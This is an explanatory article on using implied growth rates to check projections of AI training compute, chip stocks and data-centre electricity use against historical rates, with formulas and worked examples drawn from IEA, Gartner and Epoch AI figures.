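# Using implied growth rates to test AI compute and energy projections

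## What AI compute and energy projections measure

A projection of AI computing power or data-centre electricity use gives a level and a year, such as a number of terawatt-hours by 2030 or a number of chips by 2028. The implied growth rate is the constant yearly rate that would take the quantity from today's level to the projected one. A simple test is to compare it with a reference rate, the rate at which the same quantity grew in the past, to see whether the projection requires faster growth than any seen before.

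*Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026), a report by the International Energy Agency (IEA), projects in its central case that the power capacity of the world's data centres will roughly double between 2025 and 2030. Companies use these data centres to train and run AI models and to provide most other online services. Doubling in five years requires growth of about 15% a year. According to IEA figures in Electronics360's *Tracking data center capacity growth* (2025), the fastest year on record was 2019, at 18.6%, and 2025 was on course to come second, at 17.7%. Growth of 15% would therefore not be a record for a single year, but sustaining it for five years would be harder, because capacity rose from 21.4 to 114 gigawatts over the twenty years to 2025, an average of just under 9% a year.

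The comparison works only if the projection and the historical record measure the same thing. People who write about AI growth switch freely between at least five quantities, which grow at very different rates.

### Operations and chips

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as adding or multiplying two numbers. FLOP/s measures speed in operations per second. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), the leading machine in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips with a combined peak speed of 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. A 100-day training run at 40% of that peak would use about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A 200-day run would use twice as much training compute without requiring more chips or power. Training compute can therefore grow faster than hardware speed. The same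 paper reports that training compute for notable models has grown 4 to 5 times a year since 2010, while the speed of leading supercomputers has grown 2.5 times a year since 2019.

The compute stock is the combined computing power of all AI chips in service. Analysts often state it in H100-equivalents, which they calculate by adding up the speed of every chip and dividing by the speed of one Nvidia H100. The H100 became widespread in 2023 and performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Unlike a count of chips, this unit accounts for newer chips being faster. For example, Pilz and colleagues calculate that if past trends continued to 2030, the leading supercomputer would hold two million chips, ten times as many as Colossus, but would run at a hundred times its speed, or 20 million H100-equivalents. Training has moved from 32-bit numbers to 16-bit and partly to 8-bit ones, and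 chips differ in how much speed they gain from the shorter formats, so the same chips can have different totals depending on the format an analyst picks.

Annual chip sales are a flow that adds to the compute stock, which is the computing hardware still in service after operators retire old machines. In Spencer and Singh's central case, yearly shipments of AI chips rise by a factor of 2.2 between 2025 and 2030. The electricity use of AI-focused data centres, the IEA's category for sites built mainly to train and run AI models, more than triples over the same period because most of the chips shipped in earlier years are still in use when new ones are added.

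Press coverage of the IEA's *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 shows how easily the stock of servers can be confused with annual shipments. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) gave the global stock of accelerated servers, which have specialised AI chips, as 18 times its 2020 level. *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*, from the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, applied the same factor to the servers shipped each year. Anyone who takes a reference rate from either report needs to know whether it describes the stock or annual shipments.

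### Gigawatts and terawatt-hours

Capacity, in gigawatts (GW), is the power that data centres can draw. Consumption, in terawatt-hours (TWh), is the electricity they use over a year.

Spencer and Singh distinguish three measures of capacity: installed IT capacity, which is the rated power of servers, storage and network equipment; total installed capacity, which adds cooling and other support equipment; and maximum designed capacity, which is what a site could support when full. They put installed IT capacity at 68 GW in 2024 and 82 GW in 2025, and total installed capacity at 97 GW and 114 GW in the same years. Comparing installed IT capacity in 2024 with total installed capacity in 2025 would give growth of 68%, although total installed capacity grew by only about 18%.

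Dividing a year's electricity consumption by the hours in a year gives an average draw that can be compared with capacity. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* puts consumption by the world's data centres at 415 TWh in 2024. Dividing 415,000 GWh by 8,760 hours gives about 47 GW, just under half of the 97 GW of installed capacity. The tables in Spencer and Singh are consistent with this, listing 416 TWh, 97 GW and a capacity factor (average draw as a share of capacity) of 49%.

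The gap arises because a server's rated power can exceed what it draws even when busy, especially in servers with AI chips, and because few servers are busy all the time. Spencer and Singh calculate a server's average draw as its idle draw plus its utilisation rate times the difference between its maximum and idle draw. A server that draws 3 kilowatts when idle and 10 at full load, with a utilisation rate of 50%, averages 6.5 kilowatts. They then multiply the electricity use of all IT equipment by power usage effectiveness, the ratio of a site's total electricity use to that of its IT equipment, which was 1.38 worldwide in 2025. The result is an estimate based on equipment shipments, and the IEA acknowledges substantial uncertainty about both current and future consumption.

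Estimating energy use from capacity without applying a capacity factor, the share of full-load energy that a site actually uses, roughly doubles the result. According to Asianet Newsable, the 93 purpose-built AI data centres that the IEA tracks will have about 50 GW of capacity once complete. At constant full load they would use 438 TWh a year, not far below the 485 TWh that all data centres used in 2025. At the sector's average capacity factor they would use about 215 TWh. Sites built for AI may have a higher capacity factor than that average, but hyperscale data centres, the very large ones that big technology companies operate, reached only 52% in 2025.

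### Why compute can grow faster than electricity use

One identity links the two:

compute (FLOP) = energy (joules) × efficiency (FLOP per joule)

A watt is one joule per second, so the same relation holds for speeds. A machine's FLOP/s equals its power in watts times its FLOP/s per watt. Yearly growth factors multiply in the same way. If electricity use rises by 50% in a year and efficiency by 35%, compute rises by a factor of 1.5 × 1.35, or about 2.

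Pilz and colleagues estimated all three terms for the leading AI supercomputers. Power needs doubled every 13 months, a factor of about 1.9 a year, and efficiency improved by a factor of 1.34 a year. The product is 2.5, which matches the growth in speed that they fitted separately. At the largest single sites, computing capacity has outgrown power capacity by a similar margin. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a tracker that draws on satellite images and permits, the record for computing capacity has doubled every 7 months and the record for power capacity every 10 months, both since mid-2024 or shortly after. Those are factors of about 3.3 and 2.3 a year, which implies that efficiency improved by about 43% a year.

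Over several years, AI compute and electricity use diverge widely because chips become more efficient. Spencer and Singh estimate that the efficiency of leading AI chips rose 30–40% a year over the past decade. Five years of growth at 35% multiplies efficiency by 4.5, so a fleet that doubled its electricity use could deliver about nine times the compute. A projection of modest energy growth may therefore describe the same future as a projection of rapid compute growth. The factor of nine is probably too high, since the 35% applies to new leading chips while the fleet also includes older ones, and Spencer and Singh report that the gains are gradually slowing.

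Energy per task is a separate measure, and it falls much faster than energy per operation. Google reported that the energy its AI used per prompt fell thirty-three-fold over the twelve months to May 2025. Chips that improve by a third a year cannot account for most of that drop, and Spencer and Singh credit changes in model architecture as well as hardware. A model that needs fewer operations per prompt uses less energy without increasing the number of operations per joule. Using 33 instead of 1.35 in the identity would overstate compute growth more than twentyfold.

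### Growth factor and doubling time

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same factor every year, called the growth factor. Subtracting one from the growth factor gives the percentage growth, so a factor of 1.15 is growth of 15% and a factor of 3 is growth of 200%, not 300%. The doubling time in years is ln 2 ÷ ln(growth factor), and a doubling time of *m* months corresponds to a yearly growth factor of 2 raised to the power 12/*m*.

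| Growth factor per year | Percentage growth per year | Doubling time | Multiple after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.12× | 12% | 6.1 years | 1.8× |
| 1.15× | 15% | 5.0 years | 2.0× |
| 1.5× | 50% | 1.7 years | 7.6× |
| 2× | 100% | 12 months | 32× |
| 2.5× | 150% | 9.1 months | 98× |
| 3× | 200% | 7.6 months | 243× |

World data-centre electricity belongs in the top two rows, and AI compute mostly in the bottom three. In those bottom rows, small disagreements about the yearly factor soon lead to large differences. Two projections that start at the same level and grow 2× and 2.5× a year differ threefold after five years.

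Annual growth compounds because each year's increase applies to a larger base. Five years of growth at 15% roughly doubles a quantity, while adding the percentages would give a rise of 75%. Dividing 70 by the annual percentage growth rate gives an approximate doubling time in years. This is accurate enough for electricity at 15% a year (4.7 years, against a true 5.0) but not for compute at 200% a year, where it gives about four months and the true doubling time is nearly eight.

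### Scenarios, forecasts and targets

How to interpret a projected level can depend on who produced it and why. A scenario gives the level a quantity would reach under certain assumptions. The IEA's *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage* (2025) presents the agency's *World Energy Outlook* as a set of scenarios, "none of which is a forecast". Two of the three main scenarios set starting conditions and follow them forwards, while the third starts from net zero emissions in 2050 and works back. In the 2026 edition, the Current Policies Scenario assumes only the policies that governments had implemented by August of that year, according to Down To Earth's *COP31* (2026).

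Spencer and Singh use four cases for data centres, with the Base Case as the central one. The Lift-Off Case assumes that AI adoption is stronger and that supply bottlenecks ease over time. The Headwinds Case assumes slower adoption, weaker investment and local delays. The High Efficiency Case assumes the same demand for AI and digital services as the Base Case, but with less electricity needed to meet it.

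A forecast states what the forecaster expects to happen. The IEA also makes forecasts, over shorter periods. Its *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* forecasts that world electricity demand will rise by 3.6% in 2026 and 3.8% in 2027. In practice, the distinction between projections and forecasts is not always clear. Spencer and Singh call the Base Case their central projection and a balanced assessment of momentum and friction up to 2030, so treating it as a forecast for 2030 is nearly right. They label their 2035 figures as exploratory.

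A target is a level that somebody wants to reach, such as the European Commission's goal of tripling the European Union's data-centre capacity in five to seven years. In the Base Case, capacity in Europe (a wider region than the Union) grows from 17 GW in 2025 to 27 GW in 2030, a factor of 1.6. A high implied growth rate would make the Base Case less credible as a description of what will happen, but for the Commission's goal it measures how much has to change.

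Project pipelines are closer to targets than to forecasts. In Texas, large users had asked the grid operator for 63 GW of connections by December 2024, about three-quarters of it for data centres, and for more than 230 GW by January 2026. Record demand on that grid is 85 GW. Spencer and Singh warn against treating such queues as future demand, since developers may build only a limited and uncertain share of the projects.

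Pilz and colleagues extrapolate their 2030 supercomputer from a measured trend. Testing it against that same trend is circular, because the implied growth rate equals the reference rate by construction. A real check requires other evidence, such as power demand. Pilz and colleagues found that the machine would need 9 GW, more than any existing industrial facility draws.

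## Calculating the growth rate that a ceiling implies

The implied growth rate depends on three numbers. The starting value, X₀, is the measured or estimated level in the first year. The ceiling, C, is the level in the final year, which can be a physical or economic limit or a figure from a scenario. The horizon, T, is the number of years from the first year to the final year.

A quantity that grows at a constant yearly rate g stands at X₀(1 + g) after one year, X₀(1 + g)² after two and X₀(1 + g)^T after T years. Setting that last expression equal to C and solving for g gives the formula:

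g = (C/X₀)^(1/T) − 1

In the IEA's central projection, the world's data centres use 485 TWh in 2025 and 950 TWh in 2030. The ratio of the two is 1.959 and its fifth root is 1.144, so the implied growth rate is 14.4% a year. At that rate, use rises to 555, 635, 726, 830 and 950 TWh in successive years. Because the percentage is constant, the yearly increase grows from 70 TWh in the first year to 120 TWh in the fifth.

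Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives a second version of the formula:

r = ln(C/X₀) / T, where r = ln(1 + g)

For the same projection, r is 0.672 ÷ 5, or 13.4% a year. Both rates describe the same path, but g compares one year's total with the previous year's, while r treats growth as compounding continuously. The difference between them is small for electricity but large for compute, where a quantity that quadruples every year has a g of 300% and an r of 139%. According to its *Methodologies*, the World Bank applies the continuous version to population and the labour force, and considers the compound version appropriate for most economic series because statisticians measure them only at intervals. Annual electricity totals are also measured at intervals, so percentages below are values of g unless the text calls them logarithmic. The logarithmic rate, r, is more useful for tracing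 errors because it turns multiplication into addition.

It is easy to miscount the yearly steps in a projection. The period from 2025 to 2030 covers six calendar years but only five steps, and using six steps would give 11.9% a year instead of 14.4%. Reading "by 2030" as the end of 2029 would leave four steps and give 18.3%. An earlier IEA projection rose from 415 TWh in 2024 to 945 TWh in 2030, which is 14.7% a year over six steps, consistent with the agency's own figure of "around 15%". Five steps would give 17.9%.

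### From a growth rate to an arrival date

Rearranging the logarithmic formula gives the number of years until a quantity reaches the ceiling at a known rate:

T = ln(C/X₀) / ln(1 + g)

Data-centre electricity use grew by 17% in 2025, according to the IEA. At that rate it would rise from 485 to 950 TWh in 4.3 years. At 12% a year, the IEA's average for the five years to 2024, it would take 5.9 years. The projected date of 2030 falls between the dates these two rates imply.

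The implied growth rate needs recalculating as new data arrive, because a year of fast or slow growth changes the rate required in the remaining years. Gartner (2025) projected that data-centre electricity use would rise from 448 TWh in 2025 to 980 TWh in 2030, which implies growth of 16.9% a year. In June 2026, Gartner (2026) forecast 565 TWh for 2026, up 26% from 2025. If that forecast proves right and the 2030 figure stays at 980 TWh, electricity use would have to grow by only 14.8% a year from 2026 to 2030. The 2030 figure may well change too, since the newer release projects that data-centre power demand will rise from 104 GW in 2025 to 290 GW in 2030, or about 23% a year.

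### How errors in the starting value carry through

The logarithmic growth rate is r = (ln C − ln X₀)/T, where C is the ceiling, X₀ is the starting value and T is the number of years between them. Overstating the starting value by 1% therefore lowers r by about 1/T of a percentage point, and overstating the ceiling by 1% raises it by the same amount. Over five years, r changes by about 0.2 percentage points for each 1% of error.

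Suppose that 485 TWh is 20% too high and data centres used 404 TWh in 2025. Reaching 950 TWh by 2030 would then take growth of about 18.6% a year instead of 14.4%. The logarithmic rate rises by ln(1.2)/5, or 3.6 percentage points. The same error would raise the implied rate much more over a shorter horizon, because it would be spread over fewer years. Each ceiling in the table below lies on the original 14.4% path, so the differences in the last column come only from the horizon.

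| Horizon | Ceiling | Implied growth from 485 TWh | Implied growth from 404 TWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 555 TWh | 14.4% | 37.3% |
| 2 years | 635 TWh | 14.4% | 25.3% |
| 5 years | 950 TWh | 14.4% | 18.6% |
| 10 years | 1,861 TWh | 14.4% | 16.5% |
| 20 years | 7,139 TWh | 14.4% | 15.4% |

The figure of 404 TWh is hypothetical, but errors of that size are plausible. Kamiya and Coroamă (2025), in *Data Centre Energy Use*, reviewed more than 100 publications and collected energy data from 60 of the largest operators. They concluded that data centres used between 300 and 380 TWh in 2023, excluding cryptocurrency mining. Growth to 950 TWh in 2030 would average 17.9% a year from 300 TWh and 14.0% from 380 TWh. Estimates from the global studies they rated as high quality ranged more widely, from 210 to 440 TWh, and those two starting values imply average growth of 24.1% and 11.6% a year. The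 studies they rated as low quality all extrapolated from proxies such as internet traffic, and their estimates for 2023 went as high as 2,000 TWh. Energy use would have to fall by 10% a year to get from 2,000 TWh to 950 TWh in 2030.

Some of these errors cancel if the starting and ending values come from the same source. If an agency overcounts by 20% in every year, including the projected one, the ratio C/X₀ is unchanged and the implied growth rate is still correct. The errors may not cancel if the values come from different sources. For example, the energy consultancy Enerdata's *data centres power demand and digital sovereignty* puts consumption at around 540 TWh in 2025, well above both the IEA's and Gartner's figures.

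| Starting value, 2025 | Ceiling, 2030 | Implied growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| IEA, 485 TWh | IEA, 950 TWh | 14.4% |
| Gartner, 448 TWh | Gartner, 980 TWh | 16.9% |
| Gartner, 448 TWh | IEA, 950 TWh | 16.2% |
| IEA, 485 TWh | Gartner, 980 TWh | 15.1% |
| Enerdata, 540 TWh | IEA, 950 TWh | 12.0% |

The choice of source can determine whether a projection looks like an acceleration. Enerdata's figures show consumption growing 14% a year from 2015 to 2025, so reaching 950 TWh from its 2025 estimate, which takes 12.0% a year, would be a slowdown. Starting from the IEA's 2025 estimate, the same ceiling implies 14.4% a year, up from the 12% it reports for the five years to 2024. Part of this contrast arises because the two historical rates cover different periods. The implied rates differ only because the two estimates for 2025 are 55 TWh apart.

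An error in the latest year's figure alone affects both rates in such a comparison, because that year is both the start of the projection and the end of the historical record. If the true figure for 2025 were 404 TWh and the older figures were right, the implied rate would rise and the reference rate would fall. With five years on each side, each logarithmic rate would change by 3.6 percentage points, and the gap between them would widen by 7.3 points.

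The implied growth rate of a slow-growing quantity is sensitive to much smaller errors. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* gives the IEA's figures for world electricity consumption as 28,200 TWh in 2025 and 33,600 TWh in 2030, which implies growth of 3.6% a year. A later IEA report gives 28,600 TWh for 2025. That is only 1.4% higher, but using it with the same 2030 figure lowers the implied growth rate to 3.3%, a cut of about a twelfth.

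### What an error in the ceiling does

Ceilings are often less certain than starting values. Kamiya and Coroamă found published projections for 2030 that ranged from just over 200 TWh to nearly 8,000 TWh. Growth from 485 TWh to 8,000 TWh in five years would average 75% a year. They advise modellers not to project more than five years ahead. Over a longer horizon, an error in the starting value has less effect on the implied growth rate, but the ceiling is usually less reliable.

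Even recent projections for a single country still vary widely. *Estimating data center water use* (2026) reports that the Electric Power Research Institute, an American research body, compared nine projections of electricity use by data centres in the United States. Their figures for 2030, four years ahead, ranged from 235 TWh to more than 1,000 TWh. For the same starting value, whatever it is, the highest projection implies an annual growth factor at least 1.44 times that of the lowest (the fourth root of 1,000/235). If the lowest figure meant growth of 5% a year, the highest would mean at least 51%.

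The effect of such an error depends on whether the analyst is solving for the growth rate or the date. If the date is fixed at T years away, a tenfold error in the ceiling multiplies the annual growth factor by 10^(1/T). Over five years that is 1.58, enough to turn growth of 14.4% a year into 81%. If the annual growth rate is fixed at g, the same error shifts the date the ceiling is reached by ln(10)/ln(1 + g) years, regardless of the starting value or the original ceiling.

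| Growth per year | Extra years if the ceiling is twice as high | Extra years if it is ten times as high |
|---|---|---|
| 4× | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 2× | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| 1.15× (15%) | 5.0 | 16.5 |
| 1.036× (3.6%) | 19.6 | 65 |

*Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year* (Sevilla and Roldán, 2024) estimated that training compute has grown by a factor of 4 to 5 a year since 2010. If that growth continues, a tenfold error in the assumed limit on training compute changes the estimated date of reaching it by only about 20 months. For data-centre electricity growing at 15% a year, the same error changes the date by about 16 years.

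An error in the growth rate affects the date differently, because it builds up every year until the ceiling is reached. A ceiling that is 20 years away at 15% annual growth is nearly 25 years away at 12%, while one that is five years away at 15% moves by only about 14 months. For compute forecasts, whether the growth rate will hold therefore matters more than the exact height of the ceiling, whereas for electricity both matter.

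### A ceiling that itself grows

Many ceilings move. Limits such as a tenth of the world's electricity or a fifth of the world's chip production are shares of a total, and the total usually grows too. If the quantity grows at the logarithmic rate r_X and the total at r_C, the share s changes as follows:

s(t) = s₀ × e^((r_X − r_C)t)

The share grows at the difference between the two logarithmic rates. The time until it reaches a chosen level s* is therefore

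T = ln(s*/s₀) / (r_X − r_C)

Data centres used 485 of the world's 28,600 TWh of electricity in 2025, or about 1.7%. If their use grew 15% a year, it would reach 10% of the 2025 world total, or 2,860 TWh, in 12.7 years. But the IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* projects that world demand will rise 3.6% a year on average from 2026 to 2030. If that rate continued, data centres' share would grow at 13.98 − 3.54 = 10.44% a year in logarithmic terms and would reach 10% after 17.0 years. By then the world would use about 52,000 TWh a year and data centres about 5,200 TWh, nearly twice the ceiling based on 2025 demand.

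Subtracting the ordinary percentages (15 − 3.6 = 11.4%) gives 16.4 years, which is close enough for most purposes. The shortcut fails when quantities grow quickly. If AI compute grew by a factor of 2.5 a year and the supply that limits it grew by a factor of 1.5, subtracting 50% from 150% would give a doubling of AI's share every year, but the share would actually grow by a factor of 2.5/1.5, or about 1.67.

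The world total in the example includes data centres, so their own growth raises the ceiling. The total can keep growing at a constant 3.6% a year only if growth in all other demand slows as data centres grow faster. The alternative is to compare data centres with everything else. A 10% share of the total is the same as one-ninth of the rest, and in 2025 data centres used 485 TWh against 28,115 TWh elsewhere. If the rest of demand grew 3.6% a year, data centres growing at 15% would reach one-ninth of it in 17.8 years. This method changes the answer by less than a year here, but the difference grows with the target share.

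The same formula can be rearranged to give the growth rate needed to reach a target share, r_C + ln(s*/s₀)/T. The first term is the growth that keeps pace with the total, and the second is the growth that raises the share. In the IEA's projections, world consumption rises from 28,200 TWh in 2025 to 33,600 TWh in 2030, and the share of data centres rises from 1.7% to 2.8%. Data-centre consumption grows at a logarithmic rate of 13.4% a year, of which 3.5 percentage points match the growth of the total and 9.9 points increase the share.

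If the ceiling grows as fast as the quantity, the quantity's share of it stays the same. When the two rates are close, the projected date for reaching a given share is almost useless, because a small change in either rate makes a large proportional change in the gap between them. Against a total growing 3.6% a year, data centres would need 132 years to reach a 10% share if they grew at 5% a year, but 77 years if they grew at 6%.

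### Two points or a fitted trend

The formula for g uses only the first and last values. When a projection gives a single future level, that is all there is to use. The historical record usually has a figure for every year, and an analyst can instead fit a straight line to the logarithms of all of them:

ln X_t = a + bt

The fitted growth rate is e^b − 1, where b is the slope that minimises the sum of squared distances between the line and the data. The World Bank uses this least-squares rate wherever a series is long enough, and calculates none if more than half the observations are missing. UNCTAD's *Calculation methods*, from the United Nations trade and development body, gives the same formula and notes that the method takes every observation into account. However, the World Bank points out that the fitted rate need not match the actual growth between any two years.

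The two methods differ in the weight they give each year. Six annual figures give five yearly growth rates, and the two-point method averages their logarithms equally, at one-fifth each. The fitted slope also averages these logarithms, but with weights of 5/35, 8/35, 9/35, 8/35 and 5/35, so growth in the middle of the period counts more than growth in the first and last years.

If a quantity grows 10% in four years out of five and 30% in the other, its two-point rate is 13.7% a year, whichever year had the jump. The fitted rate is 14.8% if the jump came in the middle year and 12.7% if it came in the last. A projection that needs 14.4% a year would therefore exceed two of these historical rates and fall short of the third, even though all three come from the same set of annual growth rates.

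A late jump also leaves the latest figure above the fitted line, by 8% in the example where the jump comes in the last year. Starting a five-year projection from the line instead of the actual figure would add 1.6 points to the logarithmic growth rate needed to reach any given ceiling.

If the logarithmic growth rate rises by the same amount each year, both methods give the same answer, because the low early rates and high late ones balance under either set of weights. Agreement between the methods is therefore no evidence that growth has been constant, and the path may not be exponential.

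Fitting a line reduces the effect of an error in the last figure. Overstating the latest year by 20% raises the two-point logarithmic rate by 3.6 percentage points over five years and the fitted rate by 2.6. Over ten years, the effects are 1.8 and 0.8 points. The fitted rate is therefore the better choice when the scatter in a series comes mainly from measurement errors that are independent from year to year.

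*How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) models technology costs as a random walk with drift. Each technology's cost changes at its own average rate, the drift, plus random noise that permanently shifts the level. Under this model, if a real shock such as a data-centre boom adds 50 TWh of demand in one year, the next year starts from the higher level and has no tendency to fall back to the old line. When the yearly shocks are independent and equally variable, the best estimate of the drift is the plain average of the yearly logarithmic changes. The intermediate values cancel out of that average, leaving ln(X_T/X₀)/T, which is the two-point rate.

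Data-centre electricity figures scatter both because the estimates are uncertain and because construction really does boom at times. The two-point rate over a period as long as the projection's horizon is the closest match to the implied growth rate, because both are calculated from end points alone. The fitted rate is a useful check. If the two-point and fitted rates differ by more than the gap between the implied rate and the reference rate, the result depends on the method, and the analyst has to look at the individual years to find out why.

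## Where the ceiling comes from

The formula works with any ceiling, but how to interpret the result depends on what, if anything, would stop growth at that level. A ceiling can come from a law of physics, the total amount of some resource, the capacity of a supply chain, or the end point of a scenario. Physical laws hold regardless of investment, while supply chains can expand within a few years. A scenario's end point may not correspond to any real limit on growth.

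### From physical laws to assertions

The Landauer limit is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. It equals k × temperature × ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. An Nvidia H100 draws 700 watts, so at its 16-bit speed each operation takes 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules, about 240 million times the limit for one bit. The real gap is smaller because a floating-point operation erases many bits, but the limit is still too distant to affect a projection for 2030. The practical limits of present chip designs are closer. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025), a report that Google DeepMind commissioned, cites a theoretical analysis that found room for at least a fifty-fold improvement in AI hardware. At 30% a year, roughly the recent pace, a fifty-fold improvement would take 15 years.

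Resource totals, such as world electricity or economic output, are less firm ceilings because they grow and because nobody knows how large a share AI could take. Fast growth can also reach them sooner than their size suggests. Epoch AI assumed that AI used 10 TWh in 2023 and that this would double every year, and it calculated that AI would use 640 TWh in 2030, or 2.4% of world electricity demand (1.2% in its slower projection). Seven doublings of 10 TWh give 1,280 TWh, which is nearly 5%. If use kept doubling every year after 2030, it would equal the world's projected 2030 demand within 5.4 years using the published figure, or 4.4 years using the corrected one.

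Spending would reach a limit about as soon. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts spending on AI chips and data centres at close to $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output. If it doubled every year, it would overtake world output in about seven years. Growth would have to slow well before then, but this calculation doesn't show when.

Supply chains usually set a lower ceiling. Over the next year or two, the output of chips, memory and gas turbines depends on factories that companies have already built or started, and after that on what they decide to build.

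A scenario's end point, such as the IEA's 950 TWh for 2030, is an asserted level rather than a limit, since data centres could use more if demand were high enough. The useful calculation for an asserted level is the growth rate needed to reach it, and for a real limit it is how soon growth at the reference rate would reach it. Many published ceilings combine the two, because estimates of future supply often include somebody's forecast.

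### How Epoch AI arrived at 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

In 2024 the research institute Epoch AI estimated the largest training run feasible in 2030. Training compute was growing about fourfold a year, and six more years at that rate would bring the largest run to about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, ten thousand times the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4. The researchers asked whether electric power, chip manufacturing, training data and communication delays would allow a run of that size. They assumed it would last two to nine months and gave an 80% range for each constraint.

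| Constraint | Supply available to one run in 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across many US sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 450 trillion to 23 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Communication delay | not applicable | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

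The power calculation started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s using about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Each H100 needs about 1,700 watts, including servers, networking and cooling, so the cluster needed 27 MW. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the larger run would need about 200 times as much power as the Llama cluster, or 6 GW.

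The researchers then estimated how much power a developer could get. US data centres had about 40 GW of capacity, of which AI used about 3 GW. Growth of 15% a year would bring the total to about 90 GW by 2030. Other uses, growing at 8% a year, would take 60 GW of that and leave 30 GW for AI. If the largest company held a third of the AI capacity and put 80% of its share into one run, that run would have about 8 GW, more than the 6 GW needed.

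The 30 GW is the difference between two larger numbers, so it depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. Total growth of 10% a year would leave AI about 12 GW, and 20% would leave about 60 GW. The 15% rate came from forecasts by utilities, the bank Goldman Sachs and the Electric Power Research Institute. Epoch AI acknowledged that it used projections of actual growth to estimate feasible growth, which made the figure "arguably conservative". This power ceiling is therefore partly asserted, and testing an electricity forecast against it would largely compare one forecast with another.

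Epoch AI calculated that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would occupy 16 million H100-equivalents for six months if the chips used 8-bit numbers and ran at 40% of peak speed. The main obstacles to making that many chips were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the process that joins memory to the processor, rather than silicon wafers. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, was raising its packaging capacity from about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 34,000 at the end of 2024. Epoch AI assumed that chip output would grow by 30% to 100% a year, that new chips would get 44% faster each year, and that the largest run could use between 16% and 40% of the world's stock. Its median estimate was 100 million H100-equivalents for a single run, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

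The data ceiling rests on a rule known as Chinchilla scaling, under which developers increase the size of a model and its training data in proportion. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) per token (a word or part of one). With 20 tokens for each parameter, a dataset of D tokens supports a run of

C = 6 × D × (D/20) = 0.3D²

The indexed web holds an estimated 500 trillion tokens of text, enough for a training run of 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is less than the trend requires. Epoch AI estimated between 450 trillion and 23 quadrillion tokens after adding images, video and audio and allowing for poor-quality data and repeated use. The high estimate is about fifty times the low one in tokens but more than a thousand times in FLOP, because compute rises with the square of the data. The estimate left out synthetic data, which AI models generate.

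Communication delay limits the size of a training run because training handles data in batches, one after another, and each batch has to pass through every layer of the model and back. Larger models have more layers and need more batches, so beyond some size a run can't finish in time however many chips it uses. In one version of the calculation, with 60 million tokens per batch and a delay of 120 microseconds per layer, the largest model that developers could train in nine months would have 700 trillion parameters and take 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. The run would process about 230 million batches, at a tenth of a second each. The speed of light contributes to the delay, but the ceiling also depends on how large a batch can be before training becomes inefficient, which the researchers did not know.

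Power is the tightest of the four constraints, followed by chips. The estimate for power ranges from 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, matches the extrapolated trend, so Epoch AI concluded that fourfold yearly growth could probably continue to 2030. The researchers guessed some of the inputs. They also assumed that power and chip supply would tend to grow together, since heavy investment in one would encourage investment in the other.

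### What later estimates changed

Epoch AI's 2025 report projects a smaller training run in 2030 than the 2024 report did, but a higher power requirement, at about 10²⁹ FLOP and 10 GW. A shorter run can account for most of the difference in power. By 2025, leading runs had reportedly settled at about two months, and Epoch AI thought they might not get much longer. The smaller run would halve the 2024 requirement of 6 GW, but finishing it in a third of the time would triple the result, giving 9 GW. Epoch AI instead reached 10 GW by extrapolating the growth in power of past training runs, which was 2.1× a year.

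The researchers extrapolated the 2025 figures from trends and checked them for obstacles, but did not calculate a new limit. They named investment as the largest uncertainty and said that training runs above a few gigawatts might be logistically impossible by 2030. They also thought developers could exhaust the supply of public text before 2027, but expected synthetic data or other media to make up for it.

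Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* treats training time as a ceiling. In its data, runs have been getting longer by a factor of about 1.4 a year and would reach a year around March 2029. The researchers consider much longer runs unlikely. Compute for the largest models has grown 4.8× a year since 2020, but would have grown only 3.2× a year if every run had lasted the same time. This analysis and the 2025 report differ on whether runs are still getting longer. If runs stop getting longer, developers can maintain the old rate of compute growth only by adding computing power faster.

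### The limit on a part's share of the whole

If the compute used by the largest training run grows faster than installed AI computing capacity, the run takes a rising share of that capacity, and the share cannot exceed 100%. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a leading training run used about 2.5% of installed capacity, which was growing 2.3× a year.

The formula for a moving ceiling gives the date at which the share would reach 100%, which depends on how fast the computing power of the largest runs grows. At 4.5× a year, the share would nearly double annually. It would reach 26%, the 2024 study's central figure for the share that one run could use, in 3.5 years and 100% in 5.5 years. At 3.2× a year, reaching 100% would take 11 years. Epoch AI also gives a rate of 2.4× a year for the computing power behind leading models, at which reaching 100% would take 87 years.

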